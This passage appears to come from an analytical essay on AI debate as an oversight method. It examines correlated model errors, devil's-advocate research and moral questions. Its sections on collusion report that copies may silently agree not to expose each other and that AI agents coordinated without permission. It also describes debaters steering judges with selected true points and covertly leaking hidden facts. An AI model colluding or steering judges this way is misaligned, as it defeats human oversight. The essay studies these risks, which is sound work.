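Drexler thinks designers have practical reasons to choose the conditions in the middle column anyway. To get good answers, they would use several different systems to propose solutions and several others to look for flaws, and any one critic could spoil a dishonest plan by exposing it. Suppose each of ten critics has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 89% if they decide independently, but only 20% if they are copies that always decide alike.

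The strongest objection to relying on copies is that they can collude without communicating, so restricting the channels between them doesn't prevent it. Each may realise that the other is working through the same problem in the same way and will reach the same decision. In the model, either both then stay silent and expect V/2, or both speak and expect V/2 − C. Silence is better whenever the cost C is above zero.

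Copies in a debate have different tasks, however, and the one defending the weaker case may see the situation differently. Training also rewards each side separately, which should favour a habit of attacking the other side over this kind of reasoning. Nobody has shown which would influence a debater far more capable than today's more strongly.

Some critics extend the objection to systems that are not copies, arguing that systems clever enough to predict one another could each cooperate if the others will. Drexler would answer that systems with different knowledge, abilities and roles cannot be sure of such predictions. The silence model supports him when the loss from exposure is only a little more than half the value of a win, because a slight doubt then breaks the agreement, but it favors his critics when the advisers have much more at stake outside the debate than in it.

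Drexler claims that safe arrangements exist, so a single arrangement in which systems collude would not refute him. One can therefore accept his argument for large and varied groups and still doubt that two copies of one model would stay opposed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated without permission, so collusion is not just a theoretical possibility, although those agents were not opponents in a debate.

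### Mistakes that both advisers share

Two advisers may both try hard to win and still overlook the same objection. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model on both sides because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. But two copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge. Using models from different developers is an obvious remedy, provided those models make different mistakes.

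Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models to see how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

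Models from the same company shared more errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the most extreme case across companies, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

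These comparisons make the shared mistakes look more specific to AI than they are. Some wrong options tempt people as well as models, so random choice is a low baseline. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly also count as sharing an error. But a rival adviser still needs to catch tempting mistakes, even those that people would make too.

Forecasts seem to show even closer agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. For human forecasters, the figure usually given is between 0.1 and 0.3. The formula for panels of judges in *SLMJury* implies that three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones,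 compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

But part of that correlation comes from chance rather than blind spots. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 points in the same direction. Even perfect forecasters would have highly correlated errors, because none of them can predict chance outcomes. The human figures come from separate research, so the gap between people and AI is uncertain.

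*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at whether models from different developers share confident mistakes. It compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a very difficult science test. There were six questions that all four models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both usually repeated it when asked again. The sample is tiny, though. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its result was not statistically significant.

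Agreement between models from different developers can be some evidence that they are right, although that study cautions that it is not itself evidence. To show this with an invented example, suppose that two advisers are each right on 80% of questions with four options. In one case their mistakes are independent. In the other, when one is wrong the other is also wrong 70% of the time, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm.

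| | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 74% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 1.3% | 8.4% |
| Answers differ | 34.7% | 17.6% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98% | 90% |

Agreement still raises the chance of being right from 80% to 90%. But the advisers now agree on a wrong answer over six times as often, and if they are free to choose their answers, they never debate those questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. This figure captures the risk better than the agreement rate on shared errors does. In the example, it rises from about 4% to 32%.

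All these studies compared answers that models gave separately, and none asked one model to attack another's answer. A debater rewarded for finding a flaw may find one in an answer that it would have given itself. The measurements therefore probably overstate how often a motivated rival would miss a shared mistake, but nobody knows by how much. Even if a debater notices the mistake, it may have to persuade a judge that makes the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because errors they shared with it were marked correct.

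More varied advisers would help. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on research about groups and the philosophy of science to argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs should come from diverse groups of AI agents working together rather than from single superintelligent agents. They make a case for creating diversity, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that choosing different suppliers doesn't provide much of it. Greater diversity may also make it harder to keep the advisers equally matched, as debate requires. A rival trained on different data may be weaker, and in prover-estimator debate Bob has to know what Alice knows.

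### One adviser arguing every side

A person can also ask a single adviser for the best case on each side, but John Stuart Mill gave a reason to doubt that this is enough. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people have to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, defend them in earnest and do their utmost for them. If people hear these arguments only from their own teachers, with refutations attached, they never feel the full force of the difficulty that the truth has to overcome.

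Mill also considered the view that ordinary people can leave objections to experts. He asked how anyone could know that an expert's answer was satisfactory if the objectors had no chance to show that it wasn't. A single adviser's summary of both sides has the same problem. Nobody replies for the side it presents badly, so the reader can't tell whether that side's case is weak or just badly argued. An adviser that prefers one conclusion could list five reasonable points for the other side and leave out the strongest.

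Self-play debate is different even though one model argues both sides, because each side is rewarded for winning. Each therefore has a reason to argue as well as it can, whether or not the model believes what it is saying. Mill accepted a similar substitute for real opponents. If an important truth had none, he thought it indispensable to imagine them and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent.

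The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints, and abolished its traditional form in 1983. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, has tested whether a devil's advocate affects listeners the same way a sincere dissenter does. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then saw messages that the researchers had written in advance, which in some groups included arguments for a much larger sum. The arguments were the same each time, but some participants believed that whoever wrote them meant them, while others believed that the experimenter had asked that person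 to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a seemingly sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three, including the advocate known to agree with the assigned position, even though the script was the same throughout. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role, partly because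 there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

These results are only limited evidence against assigned debaters. Nemeth and colleagues measured the range and quality of people's ideas, not whether they reached correct answers, so the experiments don't directly measure the likelihood ratio of a verdict. Michael and Khan and their colleagues did measure accuracy in their story debates, and judges usually did well with debaters whose sides the researchers had assigned. A judge can check a quotation that exposes a lie whether or not the debater who found it is sincere. Sincerity may matter more when people have to come up with possibilities themselves or be willing to reconsider a firm belief.

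Making AI advisers seem sincere would be a poor way to get the benefit of sincere dissent. In Nemeth's experiments, the researchers scripted both the "sincere" dissenters and the devil's advocates, so the effect came from what listeners believed about the speaker. An AI adviser could claim sincerity whatever it was arguing for, so the claim would be just another persuasive technique, with no value as evidence.

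A model may also argue less well for an answer it rejects. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers in Michael and colleagues' debates, which helped judges find the truth. But if the model were mistaken, the same weakness would mislead judges, because the model would argue badly for the right answer. The verdict would partly reflect the model's own opinion, including its moral beliefs if the question is a moral one.

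### When neither side has the right answer

Assigning sides creates another problem, because both assigned answers may be false. In most of the experiments with human judges, one of the two answers was right by design, but someone with a new question can't be sure that either is.

Suppose that a listener gives answer A a 20% chance of being true, answer B 50%, and the possibility that both are wrong 30%. The judge picks the right answer 90% of the time if it is one of the two, and picks either with equal probability if it isn't. After a verdict for A, its probability should be

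(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 47%

A listener who forgot the third possibility and split its 30% between A and B in proportion would arrive at 78%. The debate shows that A did better than B, but that can happen even when both answers are false.

Irving and colleagues' original proposal avoids this by letting debaters choose what to argue for, so one who knows a better answer can give it at the start. It also avoids training any debater specifically to defend a falsehood. But free choice brings back the problem of shared mistakes, since two copies with the same misconception may give the same wrong answer and have nothing to argue about.

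One way round this is to let the first adviser choose an answer and reward the second only for criticising it, as Kenton and colleagues did. This guarantees that someone looks for flaws, but the critic in their study showed that it can also reward attacks on correct answers. If the critic wins, the listener learns only that something is wrong with the first answer and still has to find a better one.

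### Steering the judge with true points

Even if the debaters oppose each other and the judge reaches the right verdict, the debate may leave the judge with false beliefs about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that there are usually many honest ways to win. A debater can choose which true points to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in, and can use that freedom to pursue an aim unrelated to the question.

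In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but it has a second goal of convincing the judge that neglected maintenance was the cause. It can prove its case while selecting the evidence that most suggests neglect, and every statement may still be true and the verdict correct.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the debater mentions five signs of damage, each 1.5 times as likely to come up in a random inspection if neglect were the cause. A judge who treats them as a random sample will multiply the odds of neglect by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and go from thinking neglect 20% likely to about 65%. But if every damaged bridge has at least five such signs, the debater could have found them whatever the cause. The selection then has a likelihood ratio of 1, as do the arguments of the lone adviser who can make a case for anything.

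The opponent has little reason to correct a misleading impression about maintenance. In the silence model, exposing the trick raised an adviser's chance of winning. Here, correcting the impression would use up space without changing the verdict on whether the bridge was safe. If the two advisers shared even a slight preference for the judge to blame maintenance, neither would correct it.

Holland and colleagues show a version of this mathematically for the 2023 debate protocol, in which Bob can dispute Alice's predictions of human judgements. Alice shifts each prediction slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact. Bob estimates the right values from samples, so he can't distinguish a small enough shift from sampling error. The outcome of the debate hardly changes, but someone reading the whole transcript can gradually infer the hidden fact. The information revealed grows at least in proportion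 to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until the fact is fully revealed.

The result proves that a correct verdict doesn't control what else a debate communicates, but this method is slow. In the simplest case, only shifts below about 0.04 percentage points are certain to escape Bob. With shifts that small, Alice would probably need hundreds of thousands or millions of steps to reveal one yes-or-no fact. The theorem also measures what a reader could infer, not how far a person's beliefs would move. Selecting evidence, as in the bridge example, could influence a human judge much faster, but Holland and colleagues did not test this on people.

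A proposed partial remedy lets Bob also challenge a pattern. If Alice's recent predictions all lean slightly the same way, he can object even though no single one is far enough off to dispute. Examining more steps together lets him detect a smaller bias but requires more work from the judge. By the proposal's formula, he has to examine at least 256 steps together before this check is certain to catch any of the shifts that were previously certain to escape. The check deals with a steady bias in numerical predictions, and doesn't stop a debater from choosing one true fact about a bridge over another.

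If ordinary debates used Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater can win by exposing one misleading point, Bob would have a reason to say that the evidence on maintenance was one-sided. But debaters could also win by starting side disputes, and the rule wouldn't help if both debaters preferred to leave the misleading impression uncorrected. A judge who needs to know why the bridge became unsafe would do better to hold a separate debate about the cause, where correcting that impression could decide the winner.

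## Why moral questions are harder to settle by debate

A separate debate about why the bridge became unsafe would concern something engineers could check. But people also want advice on questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat or how much to sacrifice for people not yet born. Debate is less useful for these questions because nobody can score the judge's past verdicts, the judge has no pixel or quotation to check claims against, and the two sides may not agree about what would settle the question.

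### No answers to score the judge against

Researchers estimate how reliable a judge is by running debates on questions with known answers. Disputed moral questions have no agreed answers, so nobody can tell whether a judge of moral debates is right 90% of the time or 50%. Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for known answers, because judges who share a prejudice will also agree.

Irving suggested two partial tests of debate in the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). One uses pairs of résumés that are identical except that one name sounds white and the other black. We can know that the name shouldn't matter without knowing how good the candidate is, so debate has failed if a debater can use the name to turn the judge against someone. In the other, researchers find two experts who agree on an answer, toss a coin to decide which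 of them must argue against it, and see who wins.

These tests can reveal that debate is failing, but a judge who passes them may still be wrong about open questions. The résumé test checks for one known bias, and a judge who ignores names can still weigh everything else badly. The expert test works only where experts already agree, and it measures whether debate reproduces their consensus. Moral consensus has been badly wrong before. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a judge who shared that view would have scored well on the expert test in those societies.

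Rules that tolerate a judge's mistakes run into the same difficulty. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, ε, so that Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many mistakes. A commenter asked how to set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply suggested getting more accurate answers by putting more resources into them, such as giving teams of experts more time. Failing that, it suggested that developers raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little. More time and expertise probably improve answers in engineering, but it is less clear that they do in ethics, where specialists have disagreed for decades. A value of ε chosen to keep debate useful may also have little to do with how often judges are wrong.

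### Where a moral debate ends

A factual debate may narrow to a small question that the judge can check, such as the colour of a pixel or the wording of a sentence. A moral debate usually ends in an intuition, such as that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five others. The judge can report having the intuition but can't look up whether it is correct.

Wording can change moral intuitions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme to another group as letting 400 die, only 22% preferred it.

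A debater who picks the description can therefore often pick the intuition. The opponent can offer the other description, but the judge then has two conflicting intuitions and no obvious way to decide between them. Better qualified judges might not solve the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It even changed which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. A debater could use this by presenting the cases that help their side first, then asking the judge to accept a principle.

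Moral debaters also have good reason to ask strange questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that people could be right about nearly all the questions they normally face and wrong about most of the questions trained debaters would ask them. Moral philosophers already argue from cases far outside ordinary experience, because those are the cases on which theories disagree.

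### Disagreement about what would settle the question

The protocols that break an argument into smaller claims rely on both sides agreeing on how those claims combine. In Li and colleagues' example, everyone agreed beforehand that a majority of sound papers would settle the matter. People who disagree about a moral question often can't agree on such a rule.

Suppose a dam would bring electricity to a million people and force 2,000 out of their homes. One debater cites figures on income and health to argue that the benefits outweigh the losses. The other says that the 2,000 have not consented. The judge might confirm both the figures and the lack of consent and still not know whether to build the dam, because neither settles whether large benefits to some people can justify forcing others to move. Checking for stability does not help, because nobody can measure how sensitive a conclusion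 is to errors in the smaller claims until the parties agree which claims it rests on.

More judges may only move the disagreement. Irving pointed out that a group can accept two claims by majority vote and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even if every member is perfectly consistent. Here is how that could happen with the dam:

| | The benefits outweigh the losses | If they do, forcing people to move is acceptable | Build the dam |
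|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel would approve the dam if it decided the debate on the smaller claims, but reject it if it voted on the dam itself. Panels can contradict themselves about facts in the same way, but for factual questions researchers can compare the two procedures on questions with known answers and use the more accurate one.

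Another response is to pool many moral considerations, since debate works best with pooled evidence. But the intuitions behind them may share a source. If twenty thought experiments all depend on people's difficulty in imagining large numbers, they amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Moral debates would therefore also face the problem of combining correlated evidence, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises for research tasks.

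### An example from population ethics

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It has practical uses because climate and health policies affect how many people will be born. It also has proofs about which moral claims can be true together, which makes it an unusually clear example of what a moral debate could and couldn't settle.

Suppose that a number measures how well someone's life goes. Zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, 90 is a wonderful life, and 1 or 2 is a life barely worth living. Compare three populations:

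| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 90 | 90 million | 90 |
| B | The same 1 million at 91, plus 99 million others at 1 | 190 million | 1.9 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in B, all at 2 | 200 million | 2 |

Most people find each of these claims plausible:

1. B is better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living.
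2. Z is better than B, because it has more welfare in total and on average, and shares it equally.
3. If Z is better than B, and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. Z is not better than A, because a million wonderful lives are better than a hundred million that are barely worth living.

The first three imply that Z is better than A, so the four can't all be true. The argument derives from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the idea that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of very good lives.

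Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems leave little room for a theory that avoids the conflict. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he proved that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications, one of which is the Repugnant Conclusion. He later proved further theorems from weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. For example, one condition in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) is that if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better. Some philosophers question the theorems' background assumptions, such as claim 3 above, but this has drawbacks too.

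In a debate between such theories, both sides would always have a strong objection to make. The table uses the populations above:

| View | Claim it rejects | What an opponent can say |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare is what matters | 4 | A hundred million lives barely worth living would be better than a million wonderful ones |
| Average welfare is what matters | 1 | Adding 1,000 people in agony (−100 each) to A would be better than adding a million people with very good lives (80 each) |
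| An extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above 5 | 1 | Adding one person in misery (−50) would be better than adding 100 people at 4, whose lives are worth living |
| The best lives matter most | 2 | Making 99 million of the worst-off people even worse off would be an improvement if it let a million others flourish |
| "Better than" can go round in a circle | 3 | Someone who believed this would pay to exchange A for B, B for Z and Z for A, and end up where they began with less money |

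What this means for debate is an inference, since Arrhenius's theorems are about theories and not about advisers or judges. Earlier, an argument's survival had a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − d), where d was the chance that the opponent would expose an error in a false argument. That formula assumed that nobody could refute a sound argument. If s is the chance that an opponent defeats the correct view with an objection that the judge finds decisive, the ratio becomes

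(1 − s) / (1 − d)

If d is 90%, survival has a ratio of 10 when s is zero, 2 when s is 80%, and 1 when s is also 90%. The theorems suggest that s is high in population ethics, because even the correct theory, if there is one, has implications that most people find hard to accept. An opponent who points out such an implication is right that the theory has it, but gives the judge little reason to think the theory is false.

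Every moral theory's worst implication is easy to find, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but the judge has to decide which of these implications is the least bad.

A defender of debate could say that this decision still carries information. The theorems don't show that all the objections are equally strong, and the correct theory's implications might tend to seem less bad once the judge has heard both sides. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion because they think intuitions about enormous numbers are less trustworthy than the principles behind it. If judges find the correct theory's implications easier to accept, s is lower than d and verdicts carry some information. But the judge would have to weigh one whole theory against another, and debate is meant to replace that task with a smaller one. Debate could more reliably show that the four claims conflict, since that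 is a matter of logic.

### What the debaters believe

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes debates on questions without agreed answers. Most of the initial 300 questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Another 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether highly capable AI threatens humanity.

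Before the debates, the researchers asked each of the four debaters (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak measure of belief.

Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. When debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, every pair of models argued both sides of each question. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Lone consultants also won more often when they argued for their own view.

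Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they define lying as arguing for something one believes to be false, even if it is true. A debater who sincerely holds a false moral belief would have the same advantage as one who is right, so the result of the debate may show only what the model believes.

An invented example shows how much that would be worth. Suppose that a model's moral beliefs are right 80% of the time, that the side it believes wins 70% of its debates against itself, and that nothing else connects the verdict with the truth. Verdicts are then right

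0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of the time, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Simply asking the model what it thinks would give a ratio of 4. If its beliefs are right only half the time, verdicts are too, however persuasive sincerity makes it. Debate would be the better way to learn the model's opinion only if the model would hide that opinion when asked.

The judge's own views may also explain the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to give the same answer to a question whoever was arguing. For each question, its more common answer made up an average of 78% of its verdicts in consultancies and about 85% in debates. Answering at random would give roughly 58% to 64%. The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part, but they did not measure those beliefs. If the judge shared the debaters' view on 90% of the questions and followed its own view 85% of the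 time, the side the debaters believed would win 78% of debates, even if they argued no better for that side.

Another of the study's results fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments, one that a model had written for its own belief and one that the same model had written against it, without being told which was which. It usually rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that this is because lying takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people. Whatever the reason, the arguments that won more debates don't seem to have won because they looked better.

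The debaters could also be quick to abandon their beliefs. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers let a model choose its side and told it that the judge was someone likely to disagree with it, such as a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched when told nothing about the judge. An adviser that flatters the judge's opinion on a factual question risks losing to an opponent with contrary evidence, whereas on a moral question the opponent may have only the judge's other opinions to appeal to.

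When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker by a wide margin in five of the six pairings. These results may not carry over to human judges, because no people judged these debates, and people and AI models responded differently to the same debates in the 2026 study of general beliefs.

### What would make a verdict correct

Philosophers also disagree about what, if anything, makes a moral claim true, and what a moral verdict could be evidence of depends on the answer.

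Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a verdict is correct if it matches those facts, and verdicts are evidence only if the judge's intuitions tend to match them too. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, there is reason to doubt that they do, because natural selection favoured certain moral intuitions for helping our ancestors survive and reproduce, and the intuitions could have helped even if they were false. If so, training debaters to appeal to those intuitions more skilfully would not bring verdicts closer to the truth.

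In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine how evolutionary debunking arguments affect the main technical approaches to AI alignment, and they favour a "parliamentary" approach. In the usual version of a moral parliament, each rival theory has influence in proportion to how likely it seems to be right, so nobody has to settle on one theory. Debate could still improve a realist's beliefs by exposing contradictions. For example, someone who accepts all four claims about populations must be wrong about at least one of them, and a debater can prove this without knowing which one is false.

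Perhaps morality instead depends on what people would endorse if they reflected well enough. Irving described the target of debate in roughly this way, as what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, considering every counterargument and removing inconsistencies. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. On this view, the judge's intuitions are part of what makes an answer correct, so persuasion is more likely to be evidence. The likelihood ratio of persuasion is how often debate persuades judges of things they would endorse on reflection, divided by how often it does so for things they wouldn't.

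Researchers could partly measure this by giving judges several weeks to reconsider a verdict and hear new arguments, then counting how many kept it. They could also change the order of the arguments. If the order still affected a judge's verdict after long reflection, there might be no single answer that the judge would endorse.

Even a reliable verdict of this kind would be evidence only about that judge's values, since other people might reflect just as carefully and disagree. Irving was unsure how to combine different people's views. If each person reflects separately before anyone votes, some may end up with disastrous views, and it would matter greatly whose views prevailed. If people vote on individual debates instead, their collective verdicts can be inconsistent, as in the dam case. Irving thought some mixture of the two was probably necessary but didn't know what it should be.

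There may also be no moral truths for a debate to find. Error theorists believe that claims such as "eating meat is wrong" are all false. Someone certain of this gives such a claim odds of zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. On the simplest version of another view, moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, so they have no probability for a verdict to change. Either way, a verdict would not be evidence for a moral claim. People would also need some way other than truth to distinguish good persuasion from manipulation, such as whether the listener would object on learning how the debater had persuaded them.

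Debate could still be useful on all these views, because moral disagreements usually involve facts. If the dam would displace 12,000 people instead of 2,000, the debater arguing against it has good reason to find out and say so. Human judges have become more accurate about contested factual claims after debates, and better facts can improve a moral decision whatever morality turns out to be. That debater may also mention people whom everyone had overlooked, such as those who fish downstream. But it will do this only if it helps it win, so an interest that helps neither side may go unmentioned.

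### Whether moral questions can wait

Irving does not think debate has to settle every moral question. If people disagree too much about a question or judge it too unreliably, he wants a debater to be able to win by showing that nobody knows the answer yet. People could then use debate for other questions and leave metaethics and humanity's long-term aims until later. He would not trust even a conclusion reached by reflective equilibrium if it were to fix today's values permanently.

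This plan relies on what Irving calls a very strong assumption, that it is safe to be slow about such decisions. He contrasts them with steering a car that has no brakes, when the driver has to turn left or right immediately. Some moral decisions can't be delayed either. Climate policy affects how many people are born, so a government setting it has to act on some view of whether extra lives count, even if every debate on the subject ends with "we don't know".

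Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety since its early days, argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof, perhaps after a round or two of correcting mistakes, but philosophers keep producing new arguments and replies. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question. He compares philosophy to a computer that can revise an answer after giving it. The computer may eventually reach the right answer and stop revising, but an observer can't tell whether it has.

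If Dai is right, it is hard to know when a moral debate should end. In the holiday example, the debate ended when neither side could think of anything more that would change the person's mind. In philosophy, the two sides may run out of replies only because nobody has thought of the next one yet.

Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both as one learns. He worries about training a system to imitate only the evaluation and then searching for the arguments it rates highest. Training debaters against a model of a human judge, as Irving describes, seems close to this. It would reward arguments that suit the judge's current standards, but good philosophy sometimes changes those standards.

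In a 2025 discussion with Dai, a defender of debate argued that imperfect philosophical theories can still be useful, as Newton's physics is. Dai objected that people can see that such theories fail on some questions but can't say exactly where they are right. The defender answered that physicists began to see where Newton's theory failed long before they had a better one. Debaters might likewise show that a question lies outside the range where a theory can be trusted, even if nobody knows what should replace the theory. Dai replied that the situation in decision theory, the study of rational choice, was far more confusing.

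Population ethics gives some support to each of them. The total, average and minimum-level theories in the table agree whenever two outcomes contain the same number of people, so a debater could point out that they disagree only when the numbers differ. But their agreement on same-number cases doesn't establish that they are correct there, because all three could be wrong, for example if equality matters in itself.

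In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai writes that a solution seems to need a breakthrough in understanding how to deliberate about values, one so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Debate may be worth using even if it doesn't meet such a demanding standard, but it would need to come closer before people could treat its verdicts on disputed moral questions as strong evidence.

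### Whether a verdict without understanding is enough

If moral verdicts were reliable after all, people could act on them without following the arguments, as patients act on a doctor's advice. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that it is also important to understand why an action is right or wrong. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why it is.

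Hills thinks understanding why something is wrong is a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. She thinks people need these abilities to act well for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. Eleanor could stop eating meat, but she couldn't tell anyone why they should stop too, or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs.

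How much understanding people gain from debate depends on how they use it. Irving describes three ways to use trained debaters. A person can take the first answer they give, have a model of a human judge decide a thousand simulated debates, or judge a few debates personally to find out why an answer is right. Anyone who does only the first or second is in Eleanor's position. Judging debates personally is more promising, because an opponent has a reason to test a principle on awkward cases, which gives the judge good practice in applying it. But a judge can side with one debater just because the other had no reply, and understand little more than Eleanor does.

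One objection to Hills is that getting the answer right may matter more than understanding it, especially when other people would suffer from a mistake. A hospital manager who knows that she tends to undervalue patients unlike herself might do better to follow the advice of someone fairer. That seems right when there is good reason to think the adviser is more reliable. A doctor's record of successful treatments can provide such a reason. But nobody can compile a similar record of debate reaching the right answers to disputed moral questions, so a listener who doesn't understand the arguments has little other reason to trust the outcome.

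Hills distinguishes taking someone's word from taking moral advice, which means considering what they say and then deciding for oneself. People could treat a debate as advice. To check whether they had understood the reasons, one could ask them to explain the conclusion in their own words and then apply the reasons to a case neither debater had mentioned. Their feeling of having understood would not be enough, since persuaders can produce that feeling with inaccurate claims.
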